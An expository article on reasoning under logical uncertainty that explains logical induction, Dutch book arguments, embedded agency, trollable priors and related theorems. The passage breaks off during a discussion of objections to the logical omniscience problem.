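# Logical induction and radical probabilism: reasoning under logical uncertainty by agents that are part of their world

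## Uncertainty about mathematical facts, and agents that are part of their world

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about the consequences of what a reasoner already knows. A programmer can know every line of a program and still not know what it will print, because it takes years to finish or nobody has run it yet. More computation would settle the question without any new observation of the world. Standard probability theory does not allow for this kind of uncertainty. Logical induction, which five researchers introduced in 2016, is a method for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements and revising them over time. Radical probabilism, which the philosopher Richard Jeffrey began to develop in the 1950s, is the view that people can change their beliefs rationally without becoming certain of anything. Both theories apply to an agent that is part of the world it reasons about,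 because such an agent cannot work out everything its knowledge implies.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a computer with an input wire and an output wire, running an algorithm that the observer knows. The observer may still be unsure of the output because the input depends on a coin toss they did not see. This uncertainty is empirical, because somebody has to look at the coin to learn how it fell. If the computer instead works out whether the 87,653rd decimal digit of pi is even or odd, the observer's uncertainty is logical, because they lack no information about the physical world, only the result of a calculation they could do themselves.

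Most practical reasoning involves some logical uncertainty, according to MIRI's *New report* (2015), which introduced a paper on the subject by Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the group in Berkeley, California, where logical induction originated.) Mathematicians encounter it in a purer form. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of the Riemann hypothesis, for which mathematicians in 2016 had plenty of evidence but no proof. They also recall being tempted, when Zhang proved a bound on the gaps between prime numbers, to raise their confidence in the twin prime conjecture, which states that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two. They could not tell how much to raise it, and Bayes' theorem did not help because it is a rule for learning from observations and they had made no new ones.

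### Prices, Dutch books and conditioning

Treating a probability as a price, as Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti did, makes it easier to see why probability theory doesn't help here. If a ticket pays $1 when a statement is true and nothing when it is false, an agent that gives the statement probability 0.3 considers 30 cents a fair price at which to buy or sell the ticket. If the agent buys, it gains 70 cents with probability 0.3 and loses 30 cents with probability 0.7, so its expected gain is zero.

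Probabilities are coherent when they obey the laws of probability over all logically consistent worlds. Under these laws, no probability is negative, a statement that holds in every consistent world has probability 1, and if two statements cannot both be true, the probability that one or the other holds is the sum of their probabilities. So an agent that gives 1/6 to a die showing five and 1/6 to it showing six must give 1/3 to "five or six" to be coherent.

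A Dutch book is a set of bets, each fair by the agent's own probabilities, that together guarantee it a loss. An agent that gives 0.55 to heads and 0.55 to tails will pay $1.10 for two tickets, one worth $1 if the coin lands heads and the other worth $1 if it lands tails. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the agent loses 10 cents either way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* sets out the general result that a Dutch book exists against any prices that break the laws of probability. Lehman and Kemeny independently proved a converse in 1955, under which no finite set of bets guarantees a loss to an agent whose prices obey those laws. Together the theorems make up the classic argument for coherence, in the sense of obeying the laws of probability. De Finetti used "coherent" to mean "not open to a Dutch book", and the theorems show that the two senses coincide.

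Coherence concerns beliefs at a single moment. The usual rule for changing beliefs is conditioning. When an agent learns E, it becomes certain of E and replaces each P(X) with the old P(X given E), which is P(X and E) divided by P(E). For example, someone who assigns probability 1/6 to a die showing a six and then learns that it shows an even number divides 1/6 by 1/2 and gets 1/3.

### Why coherence requires logical omniscience

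If A implies B, then B holds in every consistent world where A holds, and perhaps in some others. So P(B) = P(A) + P(B and not A), and since the last term cannot be negative, P(A) is at most P(B). This requirement causes no trouble with dice, where an even number must be at least as probable as a six.

Garrabrant and colleagues apply the same rule to the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. If the claim is true, then 1 + 1 = 2 implies it, since the claim holds in every consistent world. The agent must therefore be at least as sure of the claim as it is that 1 + 1 = 2, so it must give the claim probability 1. If the claim is false, its denial likewise gets probability 1 and the claim gets 0. Most people would give the claim a probability of one in ten, which is incoherent whatever the digit is.

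Logical omniscience is the assumption that a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of what it knows. Probability theorists could not drop this assumption and keep the rest of their theory. The philosopher Ellery Eells, in *Bayesian Problems of Old Evidence* (1990), formulates it as two conditions, that all logical truths have probability 1 and that the probabilities of logically incompatible statements add up, and these are the axioms of probability apart from the ban on negative values. The assumption is harmless in games of chance, because everyone can see what follows from what, but no machine can satisfy it in mathematics. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, a survey of unsolved problems about agents inside their environments, use Gödel's first incompleteness theorem to show that no computable procedure can assign probabilities consistent with a sufficiently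 rich logical theory.

Taken literally, the theory describes agents who cannot learn from a proof, even by conditioning on its conclusion. Suppose D is a claim about a digit of pi. If D is true, a coherent agent already gives it probability 1, so P(X given D) equals P(X), and a proof of D changes no other belief. If D is false, it has probability 0, and conditioning on it means dividing by zero. Several writers have proposed requiring P(A) to be at most P(B) only after somebody has proved that A implies B. Garrabrant and colleagues object that this does not explain the probabilities before the proof, when they would be useful.

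The betting argument has the same problem in a sharper form. Eells observes that the bookie in a Dutch book argument needs only logical and mathematical skill, and no more factual knowledge than the agent has. Suppose a ticket pays a dollar if the digit is a 7, the agent gives that a probability of 0.1, and the bookie has computed the digit. If it is a 7, the bookie buys the ticket from the agent for 10 cents and collects a dollar. If it isn't, the bookie sells the agent the ticket for 10 cents, and it can never pay. The agent considers either trade fair but loses money in every consistent world. A bookie can do this by knowing a single theorem that the agent doesn't, so only an agent that knows every theorem is safe.

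The agent can avoid the loss by refusing to bet, and it may never meet a bookie who knows the relevant theorem. A more serious doubt, raised in the Stanford Encyclopedia entry, is whether a sure loss shows irrationality at all in such cases. Someone with no idea whether a complicated sentence is a logical truth seems more reasonable assigning it probability 0.5 than probability 1, although any price below 1 on a logical truth exposes that person to a sure loss. The argument also depends on what "sure" means. If it means that the agent can foresee the loss, an agent that cannot prove the sentence may face no sure loss. If it means that a mechanical test could detect the loss, requiring probability 1 for every logical truth goes too far, because no general procedure decides which sentences are logical truths.

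The doubt seems well founded. The agent that assigns 0.55 to heads and 0.55 to tails could find its mistake by adding two numbers, whereas the agent that assigns 0.1 to a digit of pi would have to compute pi to its 87,653rd place. A standard by which both are equally at fault is a poor guide to reasoning with limited time. Eells also wanted weaker axioms, though he thought Ian Hacking's were too weak and Daniel Garber's were too strong in some places and too weak in others.

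### Agents inside their environments

None of this would matter much if the ideal reasoner could be arbitrarily large. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate the traditional picture with Alexei, who is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller. He can hold every game he might be playing in his head. He is uncertain only about which game it is, since he knows how each one would respond to any sequence of button presses. He can leave himself out of his calculations because he does not appear in the game.

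Marcus Hutter's AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent, considers all computable environments, gives more weight to those that shorter programs can generate, and takes the actions with the highest expected reward. AIXI itself is not computable, so it has more computational power than any environment it considers.

An embedded agent, by contrast, is part of the world it reasons about. Demski and Garrabrant call theirs Emmy. Agents like Emmy have no well-defined input and output channels, are smaller than their environment, can reason about and improve themselves, and are made of the same sort of parts as everything around them. These features are related. For instance, a world much larger than Emmy might contain copies of her, and then it is no longer obvious which actions count as her output.

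More computing power does not turn an embedded agent into an Alexei. *The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) formalizes this claim. Its environment is a computation that follows the same local rule everywhere and can run any program. One example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours. The agent is an automaton running inside a finite portion of such an environment. However large its designers make that portion, the environment has greater capacity. In standard reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards, the environment usually has a fixed size, so a designer could in principle scale the agent past it.

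Logical uncertainty is therefore the normal condition of an embedded agent. Emmy might know the laws of physics and the exact initial state of her universe, and so have no empirical uncertainty, yet be able to compute only a few of the consequences. Logical uncertainty also makes her empirical reasoning harder, because testing a hypothesis requires knowing what probability it gives to the observation. Suppose a box prints "even", and Emmy thinks it equally likely that the box reports the parity of the 87,653rd digit of pi or the result of a coin toss. The printout had probability 1/2 under the coin hypothesis and either 1 or 0 under the pi hypothesis, but Emmy does not know which. If she treats the two parities as equally likely, her probability for the pi hypothesis stays at 1/2. When she later computes the digit, that probability should rise to 2/3 if the digit is even and fall to 0 if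 it is odd, even though the box has printed nothing new.

Because Emmy is part of the world, she also faces self-reference. A complete model of her environment would have to include Emmy and the model in her head, so it would have to contain a copy of itself as big as the original. Even a less detailed self-model can go wrong, because her beliefs may affect what happens. Demski and Garrabrant compare her to someone mapping an unfinished road whose builders will see the map and then build the road to prove it wrong.

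Other agents make both difficulties more pressing. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) point out in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* that an agent trying to predict others must account for their predictions of it, and so must treat its own behaviour as uncertain too. Their embedded agents predict their own actions as well as what they will perceive. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, considers a program that can read another program's source code and must decide whether to cooperate with it. Proving what the other program will do may take too long, and until it has a proof, the first program needs a degree of confidence to act on.

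Many guarantees about Bayesian learning depend on realizability, the assumption that the agent gives positive probability to the true world. An agent too small to store a full description of its world cannot take this for granted.

### What the two theories try to supply

Logical induction keeps the betting framework but limits the betting strategies that the reasoner must withstand. Each day, the reasoner sets prices for sentences in a formal language, while a slow deductive process releases theorems. The price of a provable sentence should become high well before its proof appears. Garrabrant and colleagues require, roughly, that no efficiently computable betting strategy can make unlimited profits against these prices while risking only a limited amount. This is weaker than requiring the reasoner to be safe from every possible Dutch book. They offer it as a partial solution, which covers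 what to believe about mathematics but not which questions are worth the agent's computing time.

Jeffrey was concerned with how an agent should move from one set of beliefs to the next. Conditioning applies only when the agent becomes certain of some proposition, and Jeffrey doubted that experience ever gives people certainties of the required kind. Radical probabilism is an attempt to say which changes of belief are rational without requiring such certainty. Its origins seem unrelated to mathematics or limited computing power. Abram Demski, who connects radical probabilism with logical induction in the essay *Radical Probabilism* (2020), writes that he would have had little interest in Jeffrey's view without the problem of logical uncertainty, and is surprised that Jeffrey reached it for other reasons. Demski cares most about cases where an agent thinks for longer and comes to a better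 conclusion. For example, a quick heuristic may show that some large number is very probably prime. The agent then raises its probability for that claim close to 1, but not all the way, and needs to know how to revise its other beliefs.

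## Earlier ways of giving probabilities to unproved sentences

The statistician I. J. Good recognized in 1950 that coherence requires logical omniscience. He proposed a weaker form of coherence for reasoners with limited time, and Garrabrant and colleagues also credit him with the requirement that the probabilities be computable. In 1967 Leonard Savage, a founder of the modern theory of personal probability, pointed out that the theory requires someone who has to bet on a remote digit of pi to compute the digit first, even if the computation costs more than the prize.

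Ian Hacking answered Savage the same year in "Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability". He replaced logical possibility with personal possibility, which is roughly whatever a person does not know to be false. The laws of probability then apply only to the logical relations the person knows. Someone who has not computed the 87,653rd digit of pi can give each of the ten digits a probability of 1/10. Hacking's rules also allow them to give 7 a probability of 0.9 and divide the remaining 0.1 among the other nine digits, which helps explain why Eells found the rules too weak.

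Daniel Garber (1983) wanted to explain how scientists can gain confidence in a theory T when they discover that it entails a fact E they already knew. He treated "T entails E" as a separate sentence, K, whose probability can lie strictly between 0 and 1. The agent must still know all the logic of "and", "or" and "not", and must give probability 0 to the combination of T, K and not-E. It can then condition on K when it finds the derivation. Suppose P(T) is 0.3 and P(K) is 0.4. Learning K raises the probability of T to 0.5 if P(T and K) is 0.2, but lowers it to 0.15 if P(T and K) is 0.06. Garber's conditions allow both cases, so they show that such a discovery can support a theory but not when it should.

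Two examples illustrate Eells's verdict that Garber asked for too much in some places and too little in others. Garber requires knowledge of all the logic of "and", "or" and "not", which is already beyond a limited reasoner because a truth table for a sentence with n parts has 2^n rows. His condition on K is too weak to make K mean "T entails E", because any sentence that rules out T without E satisfies it.

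Richard Pettigrew returned to Hacking's idea in "Logical Ignorance and Logical Learning" (2021). His agent spreads its probability over personally possible worlds, some of which may be contradictory, and learns a logical fact by eliminating the worlds that conflict with it. Pettigrew also discusses when logical ignorance is irrational, and holds that an ideal agent with unlimited computing power and memory should still be logically omniscient. Eliminating worlds gives a clear account of learning from a proof, but the probabilities before the proof depend on how the agent initially weighted the worlds.

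### Probabilities for every sentence of arithmetic

Mathematicians instead started with an assignment of probabilities to every sentence of a formal language and asked how closely an algorithm could approach it. Haim Gaifman laid the groundwork in 1964. An assignment is coherent relative to a set of axioms if it obeys the laws of probability over all the worlds consistent with those axioms. Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard set of axioms for the natural numbers, leaves some sentences undecided, so it can be extended in many ways to a complete theory, one that settles every sentence without contradiction. Gaifman showed that each assignment coherent relative to PA amounts to a set of weights on these complete theories. The probability of a sentence is the total weight of the theories that contain it.

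Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, explains that a coherent assignment of probabilities can represent uncertainty about which of the many structures that satisfy PA is the true system of natural numbers. It can't represent uncertainty about a given digit of pi, because that digit is the same in all of them. Such an assignment describes what a reasoner might believe after thinking forever.

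In "Logical Prior Probability" (2012), Demski gave a procedure for approximating such an assignment. It draws sentences at random, favouring short ones, keeps each sentence that is consistent with the axioms and the sentences already kept, and discards the rest. Repeating this forever builds a complete theory, and a sentence's probability is its chance of ending up in that theory. No algorithm can carry out the consistency test, because the shortest proof of a contradiction may be arbitrarily long. But an algorithm can search for contradictions with proofs of up to n steps, and the resulting probability estimates converge as n grows.

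In *Inductive Coherence*, Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016) object that convergence does not constrain the estimates at any particular time. An algorithm could give a claim about a program's output any probability until the program finished, then switch to 0 or 1, and still be coherent in the limit.

Demski's procedure also handles statistical evidence badly. Suppose it treats 10^100 sentences as independent, each with probability 1/2, and the agent then learns that exactly 90% of them are true. Each should now get a probability of about 0.9. Instead, the procedure keeps accepting or rejecting each sentence with equal probability until it has rejected 10^99 of them, the full 10% that are false. This happens after about 2 × 10^99 sentences, and it then has to accept all the rest. The procedure tends to reach sentences with short descriptions first, so their probabilities stay near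 0.5.

*Inductive Coherence* deals with part of the problem. Suppose a fast program generates an endless list of triples of sentences, and PA proves that exactly one sentence in each triple is true. Then the sum of the three probabilities assigned to the nth triple at step n must approach 1 as n grows, even if the proofs are far too long to have been found by then. So the ten probabilities for the nth digit of pi must also approach a total of 1. However, the definition does not require the probability of a 7 to depend on how often sevens have appeared.

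### The Sawin-Demski theorem

In "Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic" (2013), Marcus Hutter and colleagues asked for two properties besides coherence. The first is non-dogmatism, which means avoiding probabilities of 0 and 1 unless there is a proof. The second is the ability to learn general laws from examples, so that an agent that has checked every instance of "every number has this property" should end up certain of the general claim. Gaifman's version of this second requirement sets the probability of the general claim equal to the limit, as n grows, of the probability that the first n instances are all true.

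Gaifman's requirement is too strong when applied without restriction. In 1982 Gaifman and Marc Snir built it into a framework where arithmetical symbols always refer to the ordinary natural numbers, so every truth of arithmetic has probability 1. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) prove in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* that no formula of arithmetic can define such probabilities, so no algorithm can compute them either. If a formula could define them, arithmetical truth could be defined as having probability 1, but Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic can define arithmetical truth. When Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel replace truth with provability, definable assignments exist but computable ones still do not.

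Will Sawin and Demski showed in 2013 that trouble arises even when the agent has to learn only the simplest general laws. MIRI released their report the following year. It concerns two kinds of sentence. A Π1 sentence states that every number passes some test that a program can carry out, such as "this program is still running at step n". A Π2 sentence states that for every number there is another for which such a test succeeds. "This program halts on every input" is an example, and so is the twin prime conjecture, since it states that for every number there is a larger pair of twin primes. The theorem assumes that:

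- an algorithm produces a sequence of probabilities for each sentence, and each sequence converges;
- the limiting probabilities satisfy some weak coherence conditions;
- every true Π1 sentence has a limiting probability of 1.

Under these assumptions, some true Π2 sentences have limiting probabilities as close to 0 as one likes.

To see why, suppose that every true Π2 sentence had a limiting probability above 0.01. If the Π2 sentence "this program halts on every input" is false, then "this program runs forever on input n" is a true Π1 sentence for some n. That Π1 sentence has a limiting probability of 1, so by coherence the false Π2 sentence has a limiting probability of 0. An algorithm could then track the estimates for the Π2 sentence and output "true" whenever the latest one was above 0.005. Its output might change many times but would eventually stay correct. By a result in computability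 theory, no algorithm can do this for all programs. A refinement of the argument gives a true Π2 sentence whose limiting probability is exactly 0.

The theorem rules out any computable method that converges to coherent, non-dogmatic beliefs and also becomes certain of every true Π1 sentence. No algorithm can therefore approximate the distribution that Hutter and colleagues defined, as Garrabrant and colleagues note. Logical induction drops the requirement about Π1 sentences. If a program never halts but the axioms cannot prove that it never halts, a logical inductor never becomes certain of this, however long the program runs. That seems a smaller loss than rejecting true sentences outright.

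### Conditioning a fixed prior on each proof

A simpler approach is to choose a computable prior that respects only the logic of "and", "or" and "not", and to condition on each theorem once it is proved. Most theorems start below probability 1 under such a prior, so a proof can change other beliefs, but those beliefs may never settle.

An agent that updates by conditioning may never settle on a probability, even when its evidence is just coin tosses. Suppose it gives probability 1/2 to the hypothesis that a coin lands heads 1/3 of the time, and 1/2 to the hypothesis that it lands heads 2/3 of the time. Each head doubles the odds in favour of the 2/3 hypothesis and each tail halves them, so after h heads and t tails the odds are 2^(h−t) to 1. If the coin is fair, h − t follows a random walk that, with probability 1, returns to zero infinitely often. At each return the agent is back at 1/2,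 and the next toss moves it to 1/3 or 2/3, so it keeps making jumps of 1/6 forever. The walk also reaches every other integer infinitely often, so the agent sometimes gives odds of 1,024 to 1 for the 2/3 hypothesis and sometimes gives the same odds for the 1/3 hypothesis.

Adding the hypothesis that the coin is fair solves this case. Laplace's rule of succession, which in effect allows for every possible bias, works for any coin whose tosses are independent. But suppose the coin lands heads 5 times, then tails 25 times, then heads 125 times, and so on. The rule's estimate of the chance of heads then swings between about 5/6 and 1/6 forever. The agent could add a hypothesis for this pattern, but it would have to think of it in advance.

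In mathematics, a computable prior cannot be patched in this way. Demski proved in *All Mathematicians are Trollable* that someone who chooses which true theorems to reveal, and in what order, can push an agent's beliefs up and down at will, which he calls trolling. The simplest version of the theorem, due mainly to Scott Garrabrant, applies to an agent that conditions directly on theorems of PA. The agent's prior must be computable, obey the laws of probability for "and", "or" and "not", and give no theorem probability 0. The troll can then drive the probability of any sentence as low or as high as they like, provided it starts strictly between 0 and 1.

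The proof uses the fact that no algorithm can always halt, answer "yes" to every theorem of PA and answer "no" to every sentence that PA refutes. Suppose P(t given x) were above 1/2 for every theorem t. If PA refutes a sentence s, its negation is a theorem, so P(s given x) would be below 1/2. Computing a sentence's probability given x and comparing it with 1/2 would then separate the theorems from the refuted sentences, which is impossible. So some theorem t has P(t given x) at most 1/2.

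The troll now shows the agent a proof of "x implies t", which is a theorem because t is. Conditioning on it eliminates the case where x is true and t is false, and that case held at least half of the probability of x. The probability of not-x loses nothing before the agent rescales. The new odds on x are therefore

P(x and t) / P(not-x) ≤ ½ × P(x) / P(not-x).

The new probabilities still meet the assumptions, so the troll can find another theorem and repeat the step. Ten proofs turn even odds into odds of at least 1,024 to 1 against x. To raise the probability of x, the troll does the same to not-x. If PA proves neither x nor not-x, and neither ever falls to probability 0, the troll can keep lowering and raising the probability of x forever.

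Demski compares this to learning of the Banach-Tarski paradox, a theorem that a ball can be cut into finitely many pieces and reassembled into two balls, each the same size as the original. The theorem depends on the axiom of choice, so learning of it may reduce someone's confidence in that axiom, and a troll presents one such surprising result after another.

The probability of a sentence that PA can decide settles once a proof or refutation arrives, but before then the troll could use only correct proofs to make the agent 99.9% sure of the wrong value for the 87,653rd digit of pi. The theorem also applies to a computable version of Pettigrew's agent, provided that its possible worlds are all those that respect "and", "or" and "not" and that the agent gives no theorem probability 0. Demski proved a similar result for agents that condition on a sentence being provable rather than on the sentence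 itself. He worries less about malicious trolls than about mathematicians who mislead themselves by their choice of what to prove next.

### Eisenstat's untrollable prior

Someone at MIRI suggested to Demski that the agent's mistake was to ignore where its information came from. A person guessing the mix of colours in a ball pit should draw different conclusions from balls picked at random than from balls somebody chose to show them. Sam Eisenstat's prior, which Demski presents in *An Untrollable Mathematician*, includes a simple model of where the agent's information comes from.

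Eisenstat starts with a fixed distribution μ that gives every sentence a positive probability. He draws sentences from μ one after another and rejects any that contradict the earlier ones, using only the logic of "and", "or" and "not". So far this is Demski's 2012 procedure with a weaker consistency test. Eisenstat also treats the resulting sequence as the order in which the agent learns truths. When S is the nth sentence the agent sees proved, it conditions on "the nth sentence in the sequence is S", which is more specific than "S is true".

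This limits how far a troll can push the probability of a sentence S by choosing proofs. As long as S is undecided, it could be the next sentence drawn, so its probability is at least μ(S). Its negation could also be drawn next, so the probability of S is at most 1 − μ(not-S).

The agent's beliefs also converge, and the limit depends on which sentences nature eventually announces but not on their order. For an undecided sentence S, take a large finite set of sentences that includes S and its negation. The announcements eventually stop revealing new logical relations within this set. If the set is large enough, the agent is nearly certain that S or its negation will be drawn before anything outside the set could affect S, so later announcements barely change the probability of S. If nature eventually announces every theorem of PA, the limit is coherent relative to PA. By the Sawin-Demski theorem,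 such a limit cannot give probability 1 to every true Π1 sentence. This also follows directly from the upper bound, since an agent that never sees a proof that a program runs forever always keeps some doubt that it does.

Demski nevertheless calls this "a pretty dumb prior" and argues that any other prior that avoids trolling will be similarly dumb. The agent always expects future announcements to be drawn from the same μ, apart from the consistency test, even after a long run of proofs that someone has clearly selected. Nothing in the construction leads it to notice that about a tenth of the digits of pi announced so far have been sevens.

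A reader commenting on *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated*, Demski's 2018 cartoon version of the argument, pointed out that the bounds protect very few sentences. The values of μ add up to 1, so fewer than 100 sentences can have a value above 0.01. For almost every sentence, the bounds allow a troll to move the probability from below 1% to above 99% and back. Eisenstat showed that an agent can learn from proofs by conditioning and still converge, but its beliefs in the meantime may be of little use.

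### Solomonoff's universal prior

Ray Solomonoff's universal prior, which dates from the 1960s, is designed to learn any computable pattern. The prior probability of a string is the chance that a universal computer, one that can run any program, produces output beginning with that string when fed random bits. *Two Questions about Solomonoff Induction* explains that if the data come from a computable probability distribution, the prior's predictions converge to the true probabilities with probability 1.

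To apply this to arithmetic, list all the sentences of PA and let the nth bit of the output be 1 if the nth sentence is true and 0 if it is false. Conditioning on the axioms means keeping only the outputs that mark every axiom as true and follow the rules of logic. Each of these outputs describes a complete, consistent extension of PA. Together they have probability 0, so conditioning on them would require dividing by zero.

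This follows from the same fact as the trolling theorem, that no algorithm can separate theorems from sentences that PA refutes. Suppose the outputs had positive probability. Then some finite string of initial random bits would raise the probability of getting one of them above 2/3. An algorithm could fix those bits and, for any given sentence, try more and more continuations until those agreeing on an answer had a total probability above 1/3. This would always happen eventually, because "true" and "false" together would have a probability above 2/3. For a theorem, "false" would have a probability below 1/3, so the answer would be "true". Likewise, the answer would be "false" for a sentence that PA refutes. The algorithm would then separate theorems from refuted sentences, which is impossible, so the outputs must have probability zero.

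An agent can avoid dividing by zero on any particular day by conditioning on the axioms a few at a time. But however many axioms and theorems it has conditioned on, it still gives probability 1 to the claim that the output eventually stops or contradicts PA. The convergence guarantee does not apply, because no computable distribution gives these extensions of PA positive probability.

A reasoner using Solomonoff's prior learns to predict the digits of pi, because one of the programs the prior includes computes them. But the prior is not computable, so it does not help a reasoner that lacks the time to run that program. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, adds that versions of the prior based on different universal computers come to agree as data accumulate, but their computable approximations do not always agree.

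## The logical induction criterion

Garrabrant and colleagues let a reasoner arrive at its probabilities by any method, rather than choosing a prior and asking how it should respond to proofs. They judge only how well the probabilities it announces each day resist exploitation when used as prices for bets.

### Prices, proofs and worlds

A share in a sentence φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false. A market is a computable sequence of price lists P_1, P_2, …, one for each day, that give every sentence a rational number between 0 and 1 as its price. P_n(φ) is both the reasoner's probability for φ on day n and the price at which it will buy or sell a share. The definition of a market doesn't require the prices to make sense, so a market can price both φ and not-φ at 90 cents. The logical induction criterion is meant to rule out such pricing.

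The deductive process is a computable procedure that releases a growing finite list of proved sentences. Garrabrant and colleagues compare it to a community of mathematicians who submit machine-checked proofs to a database. In their standard example, the list on day n, written D_n, contains every theorem of PA with a proof of at most n characters.

Many shares have no settled value on a given day, because the process has not yet proved or refuted the sentence. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore value them in every world that the proofs so far allow. A world labels each sentence true or false. It is propositionally consistent with D_n if it respects the logic of "and", "or" and "not" and makes every sentence in D_n true. Such a world can still contradict arithmetic. In the first days, some worlds make 1 + 1 = 2 false, and some make the 87,653rd digit of pi both a 7 and an 8, because D_n does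 not yet rule them out. Over time the process for PA eliminates every world that contradicts PA, and no others.

With this weak notion of consistency, a truth table is enough to find every value a bettor's shares could have, given D_n, because the shares involve only finitely many sentences. No algorithm could do the same for consistency with the whole of PA.

### Traders

A trader is a sequence of trading strategies, one for each day. The strategy for day n lists some sentences and gives a formula for the number of shares to buy in each. The formula can use any prices up to and including day n's. A negative number means selling. A trader can sell shares it doesn't own, but it then owes a dollar per share if the sentence is true.

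One example trader in the paper compares the prices of φ and not-not-φ on day 5. It buys the cheaper sentence and sells the more expensive one, trading a number of shares equal to the price difference in dollars. If φ costs 40 cents and not-not-φ costs 55 cents, the trader buys 0.15 shares of φ and sells 0.15 shares of not-not-φ. The two sentences have the same truth value in every allowed world, so the trader gains 2.25 cents without needing to know what φ is about.

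The number of shares a trader buys or sells must vary continuously with the prices. A trader cannot buy a whole share at every price below 50 cents and sell a whole share at every price from 50 cents up, because its order would jump at 50 cents. It can shift from buying to selling over a range of prices, such as 49 to 51 cents, and that range can have any width above zero. With this restriction, suitable prices can be found even for a sentence that refers to its own price.

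A trader is efficiently computable if some program can write out its strategy for day n in a number of steps bounded by a polynomial in n, such as n² or n¹⁰. A limit of n² allows 10,000 steps on day 100 and a million on day 1,000.

Let T_i(φ) be the number of shares in φ that the trader buys on day i, and let W(φ) be 1 if φ is true in world W and 0 if it is false. The trader's net worth in W at the end of day n is the sum, over all sentences φ and all days i up to n, of

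T_i(φ) × (W(φ) − P_i(φ)).

Suppose a trader buys four shares in "1 + 1 = 2" at 90 cents, sells three in "1 + 1 ≠ 2" at 5 cents, and sells one in Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above two is the sum of two primes) at 98 cents. These trades cost it $2.47 overall. If the deductive process has released nothing relevant, the trader's net worth could be as low as −$6.47 or as high as $1.53. Once the process releases "1 + 1 = 2", the trader's net worth is 53 cents if Goldbach's conjecture is true and $1.53 if it is false.

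### Exploitation

A trader's plausible net worths on day n are the values its net worth takes in the worlds propositionally consistent with D_n. A trader exploits a market if its plausible net worths, taken over all days, are bounded below but not above. This means that its debt could never exceed some fixed amount in these worlds, while its possible gains have no upper limit.

A market satisfies the logical induction criterion, relative to a deductive process, if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. Such a market is called a logical inductor.

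A market fails the criterion if, for example, it prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever. Suppose a trader buys one share every day and the proof appears on day 100. On day 99 the sentence is still false in some allowed world, where the trader is $49.50 down. From day 100 onwards the sentence is true in every allowed world, so the trader is $50 up that day and gains another 50 cents each day after. The trader exploits the market because its possible loss never exceeds $49.50 while its gains grow without limit.

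A trader can also exploit a market with shares that never pay out. Suppose PA proves "φ or ψ" but can neither prove nor refute either sentence alone. A trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents, for $5 in total. At first, both sentences are false in some allowed world, and the trader has lost $5 there. When the process releases "φ or ψ", it rules out any such world. In each remaining world at least ten of the shares are worth a dollar each, so the trader is at least $5 ahead, even though PA will never prove either sentence. If the prices stay the same, the trader can repeat the purchase every day and exploit the market.

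The second example shows why the definition values shares in worlds instead of paying traders only when a proof appears. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2024), in *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable*, note that paying out only on proof would create a market in provability. If PA can neither prove nor disprove φ, shares in φ and not-φ would never pay out, so both prices should fall to zero. When shares are valued in worlds, one share of each is worth exactly $1 in total, so the sum of the two prices must approach $1.

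### How the criterion differs from a ban on Dutch books

A classical Dutch book can come from any bookie, however much computation it takes to find the bets. The logical induction criterion considers only efficiently computable traders. That restriction alone would not help the reasoner much, because for any finite list of mathematical truths, some trader's program already contains the whole list, even if the truths would take a long time to work out. For example, some trader has the 87,653rd digit of pi written into its code. If the digit is a 7 and a share in that claim costs 10 cents on day 1, this trader can buy a million shares and gain $900,000 once the process confirms the digit.

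A rule that forbade even one such loss would therefore bring back the requirement of logical omniscience, and by the result of Mercier and colleagues, no computable market could obey it. The logical induction criterion allows the reasoner to lose the $900,000. A trader can win without limit only if the reasoner repeats an old mistake forever or the trader has an efficient rule for finding new ones. A finite list of facts provides neither opportunity if the reasoner corrects its prices when the proofs arrive. The criterion therefore penalizes a reasoner for failing to pick up efficiently computable patterns, but not for being ignorant of individual facts.

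The two criteria also differ in when they evaluate bets. De Finetti's bookie wins in every logically consistent world, whether or not anyone has worked out which worlds those are. A trader who has bought shares in a true but unproved sentence must count them as worthless in some worlds until the deductive process rules those worlds out, and the trader's losses must stay within the limit throughout that time.

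These differences all make the criterion easier to satisfy than a ban on Dutch books, but it is stricter in one respect. A Dutch book guarantees the bookie a risk-free profit, whereas a trader who risks a fixed sum can exploit the market if its gains are unlimited in worlds that the process has not ruled out.

A trader can exploit a reasoner whose prices are coherent, even though no Dutch book exists against them. Suppose the language has sentences about an endless series of coin tosses, and the deductive process never reveals any results. The reasoner always prices the tosses as fair and independent, so a share in "the first toss is heads" costs 50 cents, a share in "the first two tosses are heads" costs 25 cents, and so on. On day 1 a trader spends $1 on two shares in the first sentence. On day 2 it sells them for $1 and buys four shares in the second. By day n it holds 2ⁿ shares in "the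 first n tosses are heads". It never risks more than $1, but on day 10 it is $1,023 ahead in any allowed world where the first ten tosses are heads. This possible gain roughly doubles each day, so the trader exploits the market.

So a logical inductor can't treat these tosses as fair forever. It has to reserve some probability for simple patterns such as unbroken heads. This seems a sensible requirement for a reasoner that knows nothing about the coin, but it goes beyond the classical argument.

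### Is the standard too strong or too weak?

In the comments on Aaronson's blog post *Stuff That's Happened* (2016), the physicist Matt Leifer argued that the problem of logical omniscience was never real. On his reading, the Dutch book argument requires an agent to avoid bets that it believes are sure to lose, so a mathematician who doesn't know whether a conjecture is a theorem can bet on it at any odds. Leifer applies the same idea to ordinary language. Someone may price bets on "the next car is red" and "the next car is green" as if both couldn't be true, and then see a red car with green racing stripes.

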